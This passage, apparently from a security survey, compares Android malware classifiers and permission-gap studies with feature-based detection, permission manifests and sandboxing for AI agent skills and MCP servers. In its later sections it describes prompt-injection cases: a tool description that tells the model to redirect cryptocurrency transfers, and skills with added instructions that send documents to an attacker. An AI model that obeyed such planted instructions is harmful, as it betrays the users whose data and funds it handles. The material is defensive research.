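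In *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection*, Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with apps collected from 2019 to 2021. They rebuilt 18 earlier detectors and tested them on 62,000 benign and 62,000 malicious apps. Drebin's feature sets produced three million distinct strings from these newer apps. The researchers kept the 600,000 that appeared in at least two apps and trained a linear SVM on them. It classified 95.6% of the apps correctly, with a recall of 96.1% and a false-positive rate of about 5%.

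Those figures cannot be compared directly with the original 94% recall at 1% false positives. The new false-positive rate is about five times as high, and adware made up around 70% of the new malware, whereas Arp and colleagues removed adware from theirs. Both *TESSERACT* objections apply, because Muzaffar and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation and equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. Their study is better evidence that the features are still informative than that a detector would perform this well in an app store.

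It also raises doubts about how much the full set of features adds. An SVM that used only permissions classified 93.5% of the same apps correctly, just two percentage points fewer than the one that used all of Drebin's features. In the original test, that gap was very large. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Arp and colleagues compared the methods at a strict 1% false-positive rate, while overall accuracy on balanced data can be high even with many more false alarms.

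### Results from 2026

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test so far, using *McNdroid*, a collection of 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. The collection leaves out 2015 because AndroZoo had too few usable apps from that year. The researchers trained several models on apps from 2013 alone and tested them on later years. They compared Drebin-style static features with records of what an app did when run in a sandbox and with features of its call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The table gives the average F1 of a linear SVM for each feature type.

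| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Static, Drebin-style | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Behaviour in a sandbox | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Call graph | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

All three declined sharply, but the static features held up best. This is somewhat surprising, because a program's runtime behavior might seem harder to change than the strings in its files. Combining the feature types helped in the later years, but the best combination, which used a different learning algorithm, still scored a poor 0.48 for 2018–2025.

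Nobody would deploy a 2013 model unchanged in 2025, so this test shows how such a model ages, not what a maintained detector can do. The 2018–2025 figure is also an average over years that varied a great deal. Another measure in the study suggests the old weights kept some value. A randomly chosen malicious app had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one in 2014, and still had about an 80% chance in 2018–2025. Part of the drop in F1 may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suits the newer scores.

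Kamol and colleagues also found that benign apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had. They attribute this to changes in Android's functions, software frameworks and how developers work. Retraining therefore requires new benign apps as well as new malware, because a classifier trained on outdated benign examples may treat ordinary modern code as suspicious.

Retraining again made a large difference, but the results depended on the method. With 400 new labels a month, one active-learning method reached an F1 of 0.71 on static features for 2018–2025. Another method with the same number of labels reached 0.21, which was lower than the SVM's score without updates.

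Drebin has also remained competitive with newer detectors. Song and colleagues compared the version they had retrained on apps from 2021 to 2023 with five other published detectors and their own system, PRAXIS. Drebin's F1 was 0.978 on separate apps from the same three years and 0.826 on 600 apps from 2024 to 2026. In the later set, it missed 27.3% of the malware and flagged 3.3% of the benign apps.

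This looks like a much smaller decline than in the *TESSERACT* studies, but half of the 600 apps were malicious. If the error rates stayed the same and only one app in ten were malicious, F1 would be about 0.72, the same as in the first year of Kan and colleagues' test. The training data came from AndroZoo and the newer malware from MalwareBazaar, so the change of source, as well as the passage of time, may have affected the result.

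Drebin still did better on these apps than the five other published detectors, whose F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Three of them analyse call graphs and two use large language models. PRAXIS, which uses a language model to propose malicious behaviours and then looks for code that carries them out, reached 0.92 on the same apps. Across all three of the study's test sets, including the benign apps with many permissions, PRAXIS scored 0.87 and Drebin 0.69. A simple sum of weights is therefore no longer the best available method, but it is still a strong baseline.

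### What a classifier for agent tools would need

A similar classifier for agent skills or MCP servers would need dated samples. Each date should belong to a particular version, because an author can change a skill's instructions after users have approved it. The date should come from a reliable source, such as the registry's record of when it first published that exact text. Pendlebury and colleagues checked AndroZoo's dates for 25,000 apps against VirusTotal's first-seen dates, and recommend discarding any sample with an impossible date.

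Splitting the data by date would not by itself prevent near-copies from inflating the result. If one campaign publishes hundreds of almost identical skills, a random split will put some in the training set and others in the test set, as it did with Drebin's malware families. Researchers could keep all of a campaign's skills in the same set and report separately how well the classifier detects campaigns absent from its training data.

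Labels may be harder to get than dates. Android researchers can compare the verdicts of many antivirus scanners and wait a year for them to settle. For skills, some of the available verdicts come from a single scanner that relies on language models. A classifier trained on those verdicts would learn the scanner's mistakes, and the mistakes would be counted as correct in a test that used the same verdicts. The test set, at least, needs labels based on independent evidence, such as confirmed attacks or experts reading each skill in full. It should also cover the ambiguous cases that Android studies often leave out, including benign tools with more access than they need.

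How often to retrain would depend on how fast the tools change. Pendlebury and colleagues used monthly periods because they wanted at least 1,000 apps in each. The skill marketplace described earlier grew by about 58,000 entries between two crawls a month apart, so shorter periods may be possible there if each contains enough confirmed malicious skills to measure recall. Reviewers would also have to examine a random sample of the skills the classifier passes, because the first sign of ageing on Android was missed malware, which a review of flagged items alone would not find.

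## How can an agent's tools be described by the same kinds of features?

Drebin scores an app from a list of strings, so the same calculation can score any package a program can search for strings, including an MCP server or an agent skill. Most of Drebin's eight feature sets have some equivalent in these packages, but the equivalents are weaker, mainly because no platform dictates what an author must declare or which operations need a permission.

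### Translating the eight feature sets

A skill's author can state its access in two places, the `allowed-tools` field described earlier and the optional `compatibility` field in the Agent Skills specification. The `compatibility` field holds up to 500 characters of free text on requirements such as system packages or network access. Pandey and colleagues point out that an analysis program cannot match such prose against a skill's capabilities.

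MCP servers have more fields, though none lists permissions. Developers can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it deals with outside systems. According to Model Context Protocol, a missing hint defaults to the more cautious answer, so an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. A classifier that copied these defaults would need a separate feature for a missing hint to distinguish unlabelled tools from those labelled as potentially destructive.

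According to Model Context Protocol's registry documentation, the registry also uses a file called `server.json`, where a developer lists the server's software packages and the environment variables it needs, and marks each variable as required or secret. For a remote server, the file can give the web address and any secret headers that requests must carry.

| Drebin's feature set | In an MCP server | In an agent skill | Match |
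|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Code that uses the camera, microphone or screen | The same, in scripts or instructions | Partial: no field declares hardware |
| Requested permissions | Hints on each tool; environment variables in `server.json` | `allowed-tools` | Partial: neither limits access |
| App components | Names of tools and packages | Names of the skill and its scripts | Good |
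| Filtered intents | Free-text tool description | Free-text description of when to use the skill | No good counterpart |
| Restricted API calls | No official list of calls that need a permission | No official list of calls that need a permission | No good counterpart |
| Used permissions | Declared access that the code also uses | Pre-approved tools that the scripts or instructions also use | Partial: many capabilities cannot be declared |
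| Suspicious API calls | `subprocess.run()`, `requests.post()` and similar calls | The same calls in scripts, plus commands in the instructions | Good |
| Network addresses | Hosts in the code; a remote server's address | Hosts in scripts and instructions | Good |
| None | Software dependencies | Software dependencies | New feature set |

Filtered intents don't carry over well to agent tools because Android's triggers come from a fixed vocabulary, where `BOOT_COMPLETED` means the same thing in every app. An agent decides when to use a tool by reading its description. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes this as unconstrained text that the protocol does not validate. Two tools meant for the same situation may therefore have descriptions with no words in common.

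Code can reveal some triggers. A script may create a scheduled job, edit a file that the shell reads at startup, or install a hook, a command that the agent program runs at set moments such as the start of a session. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers all three in a list of skill permissions inspired by Android's. These features would be rare. Pandey and colleagues' scanner flagged a way of persisting on the machine in only 46 of 6,309 skills, a figure they treat as a minimum.

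Restricted API calls lack a counterpart for a different reason. Android's designers decided which calls need which permission, so Drebin could look them up. Nobody has made an equivalent official list for Python or JavaScript programs on a desktop computer, so whoever builds the classifier has to decide, for example, that `requests.post()` counts as network access. Restricted and suspicious calls then become a single category.

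Names and addresses are easy to extract, and they can help a classifier recognise a repackaged copy of a known malicious tool. But a tool's author chooses them freely, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that even a tool's title may not describe its behaviour faithfully. A list of strings also captures little of the meaning of a skill's prose instructions.

### A permission vocabulary for MCP servers

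Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to give MCP servers a manifest with binding limits. They derived its vocabulary of capabilities from Android's permissions.

They searched the literature for applications of AI agents and extracted 16 uses from 11 papers, ranging from tutoring to robotics. They broke each use into technical actions and matched every action to the closest Android permission, such as `INTERNET` for retrieving web pages. Because MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, they then compared the list with the macOS permission model. They dropped permissions tied to phones, such as body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location into one capability. They also added environment variables, process management and the clipboard, which had not come up in the 16 uses. The published vocabulary has 18 capabilities covering files, the operating system, the network, peripherals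 and a few other resources.

Existing servers had no such manifests, so language models wrote them. The researchers took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000 and could process 296 of them. GPT-5 mini examined each server's code and documentation five times, each time listing the capabilities the server needed and a reason for each. GPT-5 then merged the five drafts into one manifest. The software rejected any capability outside the vocabulary.

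According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them. Few run operating-system commands or use peripherals.

The researchers repeated the process with Android's full permission list as the vocabulary. Network access was again the most common permission, at 90.5%. Some manifests also listed permissions to read text messages or use a camera, but manual inspection showed these were mistakes. These servers used a command-line program to control a phone connected to the computer. On the computer, they needed permission to run commands, which Android's list did not express well. Android's list was therefore a useful starting point, but using its permission names unchanged would have produced misleading features.

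### How accurate are the manifests?

Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers by opening an issue on each project's GitHub page. About 74% of the issues received no reply. Developers accepted 17 manifests as correct and complete and rejected four, while four more were still under discussion. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 manifests that developers either accepted or rejected. The developers who replied reported no missing capabilities, but some may have only skimmed the manifests.

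They objected to excess access. One developer said that the server worked only with web APIs and did not need to read local files. Another wanted the server to be able to read only the environment variables it uses. The features are too coarse to capture this limit, because the capability "read environment variables" applies both to a server that reads its own settings and to one that collects every secret on the machine.

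Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones. Each manifest had a yes-or-no entry for each of 17 capabilities, and the handwritten and generated manifests matched on 787 of the 816 entries (96.4%). They were identical for 28 servers.

This percentage makes the generator look better than it is, because most of the entries are capabilities that the server clearly lacks. If a server needs about three capabilities, as the shares above suggest, an empty manifest would match about 82% of the entries. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generator missed. On the same assumption, the 48 servers have roughly 144 capabilities, so the generator missed about 16% of them. The paper gives a recall of 0.96, which is hard to reconcile with 23 omissions. The generated manifests still look good enough for a developer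 to correct, but a classifier trained on them would learn from data with some features missing.

### What the sandbox stopped

AgentBound enforces a manifest by running the server in a container, an isolated environment that begins with no access. When the server starts, the user limits each declared capability to a specific resource, such as one folder or web address. The container adds less than a millisecond to each operation.

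Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that stole a private login key. Outside a container, the server read the key and sent it out. Inside a container with the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When file access was also blocked, it could not reach the key.

They then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight attacks and failed to stop five, and the result for the last server depended on which of its attacks was used. Two of the eight stopped attacks came from a maps server and a weather server that changed the address of the service they contacted. The container's firewall blocked them because it allowed only the original address. The other six tried to reach files, commands or other system resources outside their permissions.

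In the five failures, the attack either stayed within the permitted access or did not touch system resources. In one, a server for telling the time had a tool description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. Another exploited a flaw in how a server built queries to a database it needed in order to work. A classifier based on capabilities would also have difficulty with the time server, because the harmful instruction adds nothing to the server's list of capabilities.

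The tests were small and favoured the sandbox. The researchers wrote the manifests for 10 of the 14 servers by hand, and one tester approved the specific permissions. An ordinary user might approve a whole home folder where the tester approved a single directory.

### Reading capabilities from the code

AgentBound relies on a language model to read each server. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to Drebin's method and searched the code for particular calls. They downloaded 2,562 servers listed on the site MCP Market. Their software converted each program into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its statements, and compared the calls in it with a list of sensitive ones. If it could not parse a file, it searched the text for patterns.

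| Resource | Examples of calls | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Network | `connect()`, `socket.bind()` | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | `os.system()`, `subprocess.call()` | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | `open()`, `write()` | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | `malloc()`, `ctypes.CDLL()` | 25 | 1% |

The file figure is far below AgentBound's 74%, partly because AgentBound covered only popular servers. In the 2025 study, 62% of the 47 servers with 1,001 to 10,000 stars used file calls. The method probably matters too, because a search finds only the calls on its list, while a language model can infer file access from documentation or unfamiliar functions. Training and test data for a classifier should therefore come from the same extraction program, or the classifier may learn which program produced a feature.

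In Li and colleagues' data, more popular servers are more likely to make system calls. The share is 45% for servers with up to ten stars, 68% for those with 101 to 1,000, and 91% for those with 1,001 to 10,000. Li and colleagues conclude instead that less popular servers use more dangerous calls, because servers with at most ten stars account for 1,837 of the "calls" they counted. But those figures evidently count servers, since the totals for all the star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers. The low-star total is large because most servers have few stars.

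Pandey and colleagues found a similar but milder trend in skills, with the share that had notable exposure rising with popularity on both marketplaces they studied. Widely used tools tend to do more, so a classifier that treated system calls as a sign of malice would often flag the tools people rely on most.

The other code-reading tool, mcp-sec-audit, also produces a score. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes its hand-written rulebook of keywords and text patterns for capabilities such as command execution and file writing. The program searches Python code and tool descriptions for matches. It assigns each capability it finds a confidence value, multiplies that by a severity weight and adds up the results. The calculation resembles Drebin's, except that people chose the weights.

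Huang and colleagues ran the program on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions based on 45 real servers. It flagged 367 (74.7%), but scores averaged only about 10 out of 100, and it rated 92.3% as low risk. The test had no benign samples, so there is no false-positive rate. A rule that matches the word "write" could flag many poisoned descriptions and just as many harmless ones.

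The second test used nine servers that security trainers had deliberately made vulnerable. The static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it cannot yet analyse JavaScript. This is a serious gap, since JavaScript is one of the two main languages used for MCP. A separate part of the program, which runs each server in a sandbox and sends it hostile inputs, flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers scored 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to prompt injection, so the score may reflect something all five did in the sandbox rather than their individual flaws.

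### A report-upload skill as a feature vector

Pandey and colleagues describe a hypothetical skill that shows how the translation works. Its instructions tell the agent to run a Python script through the shell. The script reads a report from the user's disk, takes an access token from an environment variable and sends the report to an outside service.

Suppose the frontmatter contains `allowed-tools: Bash(python:*)`, the script calls `os.getenv()` and `requests.post()`, and the service is at `reports.example.com`. Suppose also that the training collection contained only the 14 feature strings below. As in Drebin, each string has a prefix showing which set it came from.

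| Position | Feature | Value | Reason |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | `declared::shell` | 1 | `allowed-tools` pre-approves a shell command |
| 2 | `declared::network` | 0 | The author lists no network tool |
| 3 | `capability::shell` | 1 | The instructions run the script from the shell |
| 4 | `capability::file_read` | 1 | The script opens the report |
| 5 | `capability::file_write` | 0 | The script writes no file |
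| 6 | `capability::credentials` | 1 | The script reads the token |
| 7 | `capability::network` | 1 | The script sends the report |
| 8 | `capability::camera` | 0 | The script uses no camera |
| 9 | `used::shell` | 1 | The skill declares and uses the shell |
| 10 | `used::network` | 0 | The skill uses the network without declaring it |
| 11 | `call::os.getenv` | 1 | The call appears in the script |
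| 12 | `call::requests.post` | 1 | The call appears in the script |
| 13 | `call::os.system` | 0 | The call does not appear |
| 14 | `host::reports.example.com` | 1 | The address appears in the script |

The skill becomes the vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1). A linear classifier would add the weights of the nine features that are present. Several of these features overlap, as Drebin's text-message features do. `requests.post()` and the network capability record the same action, as do `os.getenv()` and the credential capability.

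If a second skill runs the same script but sends the report to an attacker, only position 14 changes, from 1 to 0. A new address has no position in the vector, so the theft appears only as the absence of a familiar host.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that a reviewer of such a skill should ask how sensitive the report is, what the token allows and whether the destination is authorised. None of the 14 features covers these points. A reviewer can use the vector to identify the skill as one to check, but the two versions have almost the same vector.

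### Shell access covers most other capabilities

A program with a shell can usually do everything else on the example's list of capabilities. Pan and colleagues note that a single command may read files, change code, install packages or contact an outside service. Pre-approving `Bash(python:*)` grants nearly as much access, since a Python program can do all of these things too.

Android apps can also run external commands, but the app's permissions normally still limit what those commands can do. A skill's commands have no such limit within the agent's session.

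The two simple ways to record shell access both lose information. If the classifier records only `capability::shell`, a skill that formats text and a skill that copies login keys may get the same value. If it also marks every capability that the shell makes possible, all skills with a shell look alike. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of shell execution in half of the skills they examined, so either choice would make many skills hard to tell apart.

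A third option is to record what the skill makes the shell do. In SkillGuard, the permission system by Pan and colleagues, a second, read-only agent examines a working agent's shell command before it runs, along with any scripts it refers to, and lists the narrower permissions they need. SkillGuard compares these with the skill's manifest. In one of the researchers' examples, a skill for editing Word documents contains an added instruction to run `file_backup.py`, which sends the document to an attacker. SkillGuard finds that the script needs permission to send data to the web, which the manifest does not grant, and blocks the command.

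A classifier could use the same inference before installation and set `capability::network` to 1 only if a command or script contacts the network. SkillGuard's categories seem broad enough for this. Two of the researchers read 1,260 skills and recorded every object, such as a file or a web page, that a skill explicitly told the agent to act on. All but one of the 1,408 objects fitted the categories. But it was less clear which category applied. The two researchers' choices had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

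Narrower permissions still leave a lot of room for harm. In tests with three coding agents on 50 skills with malicious instructions added, SkillGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 36.7% to 18.0% when the instructions were blatant and from 35.3% to 20.7% when they blended in with the skill. After analysing the errors, the researchers called for finer permissions, especially lists of approved values for high-risk permissions.

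### Common features carry little information

A feature can raise suspicion only if it is more common in malicious tools than in benign ones. For a given share of benign tools with the feature, finding it raises the odds of malice (the ratio of malicious to benign tools) most when every malicious tool has it. The odds are then multiplied by 1 divided by that share. If half of all benign tools have the feature, the odds can at most double.

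The next table applies this limit to the shares measured by Bühler and colleagues and by Pandey and colleagues. These shares cover all the tools examined, but they reasonably approximate the shares for benign tools as long as malicious ones are rare.

| Feature | Tools examined | Share with the feature | Odds multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Network access | 296 MCP servers | 83.1% | 1.2 |
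| Environment reads | 296 MCP servers | 79.6% | 1.3 |
| File reads | 296 MCP servers | 74.1% | 1.3 |
| Shell execution | 6,309 skills | 50% | 2.0 |
| Network access | 6,309 skills | 31% | 3.2 |
| Credential access | 6,309 skills | 13% | 7.7 |

On Android, a single permission could be a much better sign of malware than it is for agent tools. In the data described earlier, permission to receive text messages multiplied the odds that an app was malware by about 16, even though most malware lacked it. Few ordinary apps have any reason to receive text messages, whereas most useful agent tools have to read files or contact a server.

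Some features that sound alarming are even less useful. Security guides advise developers to fix the exact version of every package their software depends on, because a later version could contain malicious code. But of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' collection that declare a dependency, 2,830 (99%) leave at least one version open, so this feature does little to distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones.

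The absence of capabilities may be more useful to a classifier than their presence. Pandey and colleagues' scanner judged none of the 3,658 skills with low exposure, 58% of the collection, to be suspicious or malicious. A marketplace could therefore use capabilities to decide which skills need a closer look. The evidence is somewhat circular, because the same scanner produced both the exposure levels and the verdicts. It could also have missed harmful instructions in skills with few capabilities.

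Only 397 skills, or 6.3%, combined credential access with network access, which together could let a skill send secrets off the machine. By the same calculation, this pair could multiply the odds by up to 16. A linear classifier would need a separate feature for the pair. Pandey and colleagues recommend that marketplaces prioritize such combinations for human review, and 397 skills are few enough for people to read. The legitimate version of the report-upload skill would also be among them, since it needs a token and a network connection to upload the report.

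## What does a gap between declared and used permissions reveal?

Let D be the set of permissions an author declares and U the set that the code or instructions use. Over-declaration is D \ U, the permissions declared but not used, and under-declaration is U \ D, the permissions used but not declared. If an app declares `INTERNET` and `CAMERA` but its code uses `INTERNET` and `READ_CONTACTS`, then D \ U = {`CAMERA`} and U \ D = {`READ_CONTACTS`}.

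An analyst can read D from the manifest but has to estimate U, and the method biases the estimate. Static analysis tends to make U too large, because it includes code that never runs. A permission wrongly included in U is missing from D \ U if the developer declared it and appears in U \ D if the developer did not. Static analysis therefore tends to understate over-declaration and overstate under-declaration. Testing has the opposite bias, because it covers only the code that happens to run. *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface* (Bartel, Klein and colleagues, 2012) recommends combining the two methods to get an upper and a lower bound. The paper uses "permission gap" for over-declaration alone.

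### How Stowaway measured over-declaration

To find U for an Android app, an analyst needs to know which permission each API call requires. Android's documentation once gave this information for only 78 functions. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) worked out the rest by modifying Android 2.2 to record every permission check, calling as many of the API's functions as they could, and noting which checks each call triggered.

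The researchers began with Randoop, an automatic test generator that uses the results of some functions as inputs to others. It ran 60% of the API's 16,732 functions without an error. Others needed special inputs or had to run in a particular order, so the researchers built a second generator whose tests a person could edit, which raised coverage to 85%. They then ran the tests with and without the relevant permissions. If a call failed without a permission and succeeded with it, the entry for that call in their permission map was correct.

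The finished map listed 1,259 calls that check permissions. It also revealed six errors in the documentation, one of which named a permission that did not exist. Five of the 900 apps the researchers later analysed requested that nonexistent permission.

Their tool, Stowaway, disassembles an app, uses the map to look up the permissions its operations need, and compares them with the permissions declared in the manifest. Drebin later used the same method to match calls with permissions.

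Felt and colleagues applied Stowaway to 940 apps, most of them among the most popular in the official Android Market in October 2010. They reviewed 40 by hand and confirmed 17 of the 18 that Stowaway had flagged as over-privileged. Of the other 900, Stowaway flagged 323 (35.8%).

The results are less certain for apps that use reflection, which lets a program call a function by a name supplied while it is running. A static tool can't always identify that function, and if it misses one, a permission the app needs can look unnecessary. Stowaway flagged 32.7% of the 795 apps in which it could account for every reflective call, but 53.3% of the other 105. Felt and colleagues suspect that tool errors explain part of the difference, and that developers who write more complicated code also make more mistakes.

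Most of the gaps were small. Among the flagged apps with no unresolved reflection, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. The researchers concluded that developers were trying to request only what they needed but often misunderstood the system.

One common mistake was requesting a permission for work that another app would do. An app can take a picture by opening the phone's own camera app, and then only the camera app needs the permission. Of the apps that unnecessarily requested `CAMERA`, 81% opened the camera app instead of using the camera directly. Other developers confused permissions with similar names, copied wrong advice from message boards, or forgot to remove permissions they had added for testing. About 8% of the over-privileged apps requested location permissions that Android had deprecated in 2008.

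Some developers may have requested extra permissions on purpose, but for convenience rather than malice. At the time, an app did not update automatically if the new version needed more permissions, so developers had a reason to ask for them early.

### Unused permissions as attack surface

An unused permission is harmless while the app does only what its author intended, but it can help an attacker who takes control of the app. Bartel and colleagues describe an app that has Internet access and declares `CAMERA` without using it. An attacker exploits a memory flaw in one of the app's libraries to take pictures and send them out. If the developer had not declared `CAMERA`, the attacker could still have broken into the app but could not have used the camera. The researchers compare an unused permission to an unneeded open firewall port. Both enlarge the attack surface, the ways an attacker can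 enter a system and cause damage.

Bartel and colleagues calculate an app's required permissions with a matrix, M. Each row of M is an API function and each column is a permission, and an entry is 1 if the function checks that permission. A vector, A, has a 1 for every function the app can reach. The product A × M, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, gives the permissions the app needs.

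Suppose functions 1 and 2 check permission p₁, function 3 checks nothing and function 4 checks p₂. An app that reaches only the first three functions has A = (1, 1, 1, 0), and the product is (1, 0), so the app needs only p₁. If the developer declared both permissions, the gap D \ U is {p₂}.

The researchers filled in M through static analysis of Android's own code. They could compare 671 functions with the map that Felt and colleagues had built by testing. The two maps agreed on 552 functions, and the static analysis listed extra permissions for the other 119. Some of the extra permissions were real requirements that the tests had not triggered. For example, one function needs permission to read the phone's state only if the number it receives is the voicemail number.

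Bartel and colleagues found unused permissions in 94 of 742 apps from an alternative market (12.7%) and 124 of 679 from the official one (18.3%), although their introduction gives 35 for the official market instead of 124. These rates describe relatively simple apps because the researchers excluded every app that used reflection or loaded code while running, which removed 44% of the apps collected from the alternative market and 67% of those from the official one. As in the Stowaway study, most of the over-privileged apps had just one unnecessary permission.

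### How Drebin's features encode the gap

Drebin has no feature for the gap itself, but three of its feature sets record it between them. Consider one permission and one API call that requires it. Let d = 1 if the app declares the permission and u = 1 if its code contains the call. Three features can then add to the score:

- the requested permission, with weight w₂, if d = 1
- the restricted API call, with weight w₅, if u = 1
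- the used permission, with weight w₆, if d and u are both 1

Their total contribution is w₂d + w₅u + w₆du.

| The app | d | u | Contribution to the score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Neither declares nor uses the permission | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only declares it (over-declaration) | 1 | 0 | w₂ |
| Only uses it (under-declaration) | 0 | 1 | w₅ |
| Declares and uses it | 1 | 1 | w₂ + w₅ + w₆ |

With three weights, the learning algorithm can give over-declaration, under-declaration and a match whatever scores fit the training data. Suppose w₂ = 0.6, w₅ = 0.9 and w₆ = −1.2. Over-declaration then adds 0.6, under-declaration adds 0.9 and a match adds 0.3, so either mismatch looks more suspicious than a match. Without the used-permission feature, a match would have to add 1.5, the sum of w₂ and w₅.

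The scoring details depend on the version of Drebin. *When the Guard failed the Droid* (Berger, Hajaj and Dvir, 2020) describes an implementation that lists a call as restricted only if the app did not declare the required permission. A match then adds w₂ + w₆, while w₅ applies only to under-declaration. This version can still score all three cases separately, but its weights have different meanings. It also no longer records which restricted functions an app calls when it has declared the required permissions.

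Used permissions appeared only once in the lists of top features for Drebin's 20 largest malware families, and restricted API calls appeared for only two families. The gap between declared and used permissions therefore does not seem to have been a leading reason for Drebin's detections.

These lists don't rule out that the gap was useful, because Arp and colleagues selected only the features that raised malware scores the most. If the algorithm had learned to treat a match between declared and used permissions as a sign that an app is benign, w₆ would be negative, as in the example, and the feature would not appear in the lists. Retraining the classifier without used permissions would test this more directly.

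### What skill authors declare

In the collection of 6,309 agent skills described earlier, 6,061 had frontmatter that software could read. Only 770 of these (12.7%) listed any tools in the `allowed-tools` field. For the other 5,291, D is empty and U \ D equals U, so a reviewer learns nothing from the gap beyond what the skill can do.

Pandey and colleagues checked the 770 declarations against the capabilities their scanner inferred from each skill's files. They compared five classes of capability that both the field and the scanner could express, including shell execution, network access and file reading. They left out credentials and environment variables, which the field cannot express.

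| Declaration compared with inferred capabilities | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matches | 166 | 22% |
| Under-declares only | 300 | 39% |
| Over-declares only | 147 | 19% |
| Under-declares one class and over-declares another | 157 | 20% |

Altogether, 457 skills (59%) under-declared at least one class and 304 (39%) over-declared at least one.

Authors mostly under-declared shell execution and network access, but over-declared file reading and, to a lesser extent, the ability to direct other agents. According to Pandey and colleagues, authors tend to list abilities that are easy to name and to miss more diffuse ones.

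Some omissions may be deliberate and harmless. Listed tools run without confirmation, so a cautious author might leave the shell off the list so that the user still has to approve each command. The comparison would count this skill as under-declared, even though its author chose the safer option.

### Why the Android pattern reverses

An Android developer soon notices a missing permission because the call fails, but an unnecessary one causes no visible problem. The permission mistakes that remain at publication are therefore mostly over-declarations.

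An agent can still use a tool that a skill's author forgot to list, perhaps after asking the user, so the author has little reason to complete the list. Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to this lack of enforcement. They note that studies of browser extensions and voice assistants, whose platforms did enforce permissions, found the same over-requesting as on Android.

The two errors also have different effects. An under-declared skill can mislead a reviewer about which tools it can use, but the agent still asks the user to confirm before using the tools its author left out. An over-declared skill removes those prompts for tools it doesn't need. If an attacker later manipulates the agent, those tools may be available without the user's approval, much like the unused camera permission in the Android example.

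Lack of enforcement can't fully explain the under-declaring, because neither marketplace's skills face enforcement of the field, yet their rates differed greatly. On ClawHub, 88% of the skills with a declaration under-declared something, compared with 31% on skillsmp. By these percentages, ClawHub supplied about three-quarters of the under-declaring skills. Its skills also used the field more often (17.7% compared with 9.9%), so declaring more often did not mean declaring more accurately. Shared templates or a few prolific publishers might account for some of the difference, since a single publisher contributed 266 of the skills in the full collection.

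The measurements also depend on U, which language models determined by reading the files. A skill could wrongly count as under-declared if a model mistook a command in an example for something the skill runs, or as over-declared if the model missed a file read. The models found file reading in only 35% of all skills, so missed reads may explain part of the apparent over-declaration in that class.

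Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, and 84% received the same verdict as before on whether they were malicious. The researchers give no equivalent figure for the capability labels used here. They have an interest in the scanner, which no third party has evaluated, and they do not publish the scan reports, so outsiders cannot recalculate the gap.

Sandbox runs provide some support for the main finding. Of the skills with declarations, 91 used at least one of the five capability classes during a run, and 54 of those used an undeclared one. But most skills ran only once, with no comparison run without the skill, so some of this activity may have come from the agent itself.

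### MCP tools that do something else

For an MCP server, the closest thing to D is the developer's description of each tool. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these descriptions with the code of Python servers. They counted a tool's name and input format as part of its description, along with the descriptive text, because a model sees all three when it chooses a tool.

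They call a tool inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

- its claimed functions differ from its actual functions
- it has side effects that the description does not disclose

A function counts as a mismatch if it is declared but missing, or present but undeclared. A side effect counts only if it is not fully declared. The researchers define side effects to include changes to stored data or settings, heavy use of computing resources, and the transfer of sensitive data to an outside service.

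The program DCIChecker collects a tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls, and any sensitive API calls. It then prompts a language model twice, once to check whether the description and code are consistent and once to check whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to decide between them. The extra prompts made a large difference in a test on 400 tools that people had labelled. With the first question alone, DCIChecker found only 47% of the mismatches. With the opposite question, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false.

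The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description, perhaps partly because the Python development kit can generate descriptions from code comments, which some developers leave out. DCIChecker compared the other 17,030 tools and found 1,907 inconsistent, which is 11.2% of those compared and 9.9% of all the tools. Inconsistent tools appeared in 35% of the servers.

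The true share may be slightly higher. The test set included 200 tools that DCIChecker had passed, and people found five mismatches among them. If mismatches were equally common among all the tools it passed, the total would be about 13% of the tools compared, even after subtracting false alarms.

Most of these mismatches did not involve hidden access. In the most common type, at 35.4%, the description promised functions the code did not have. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools.

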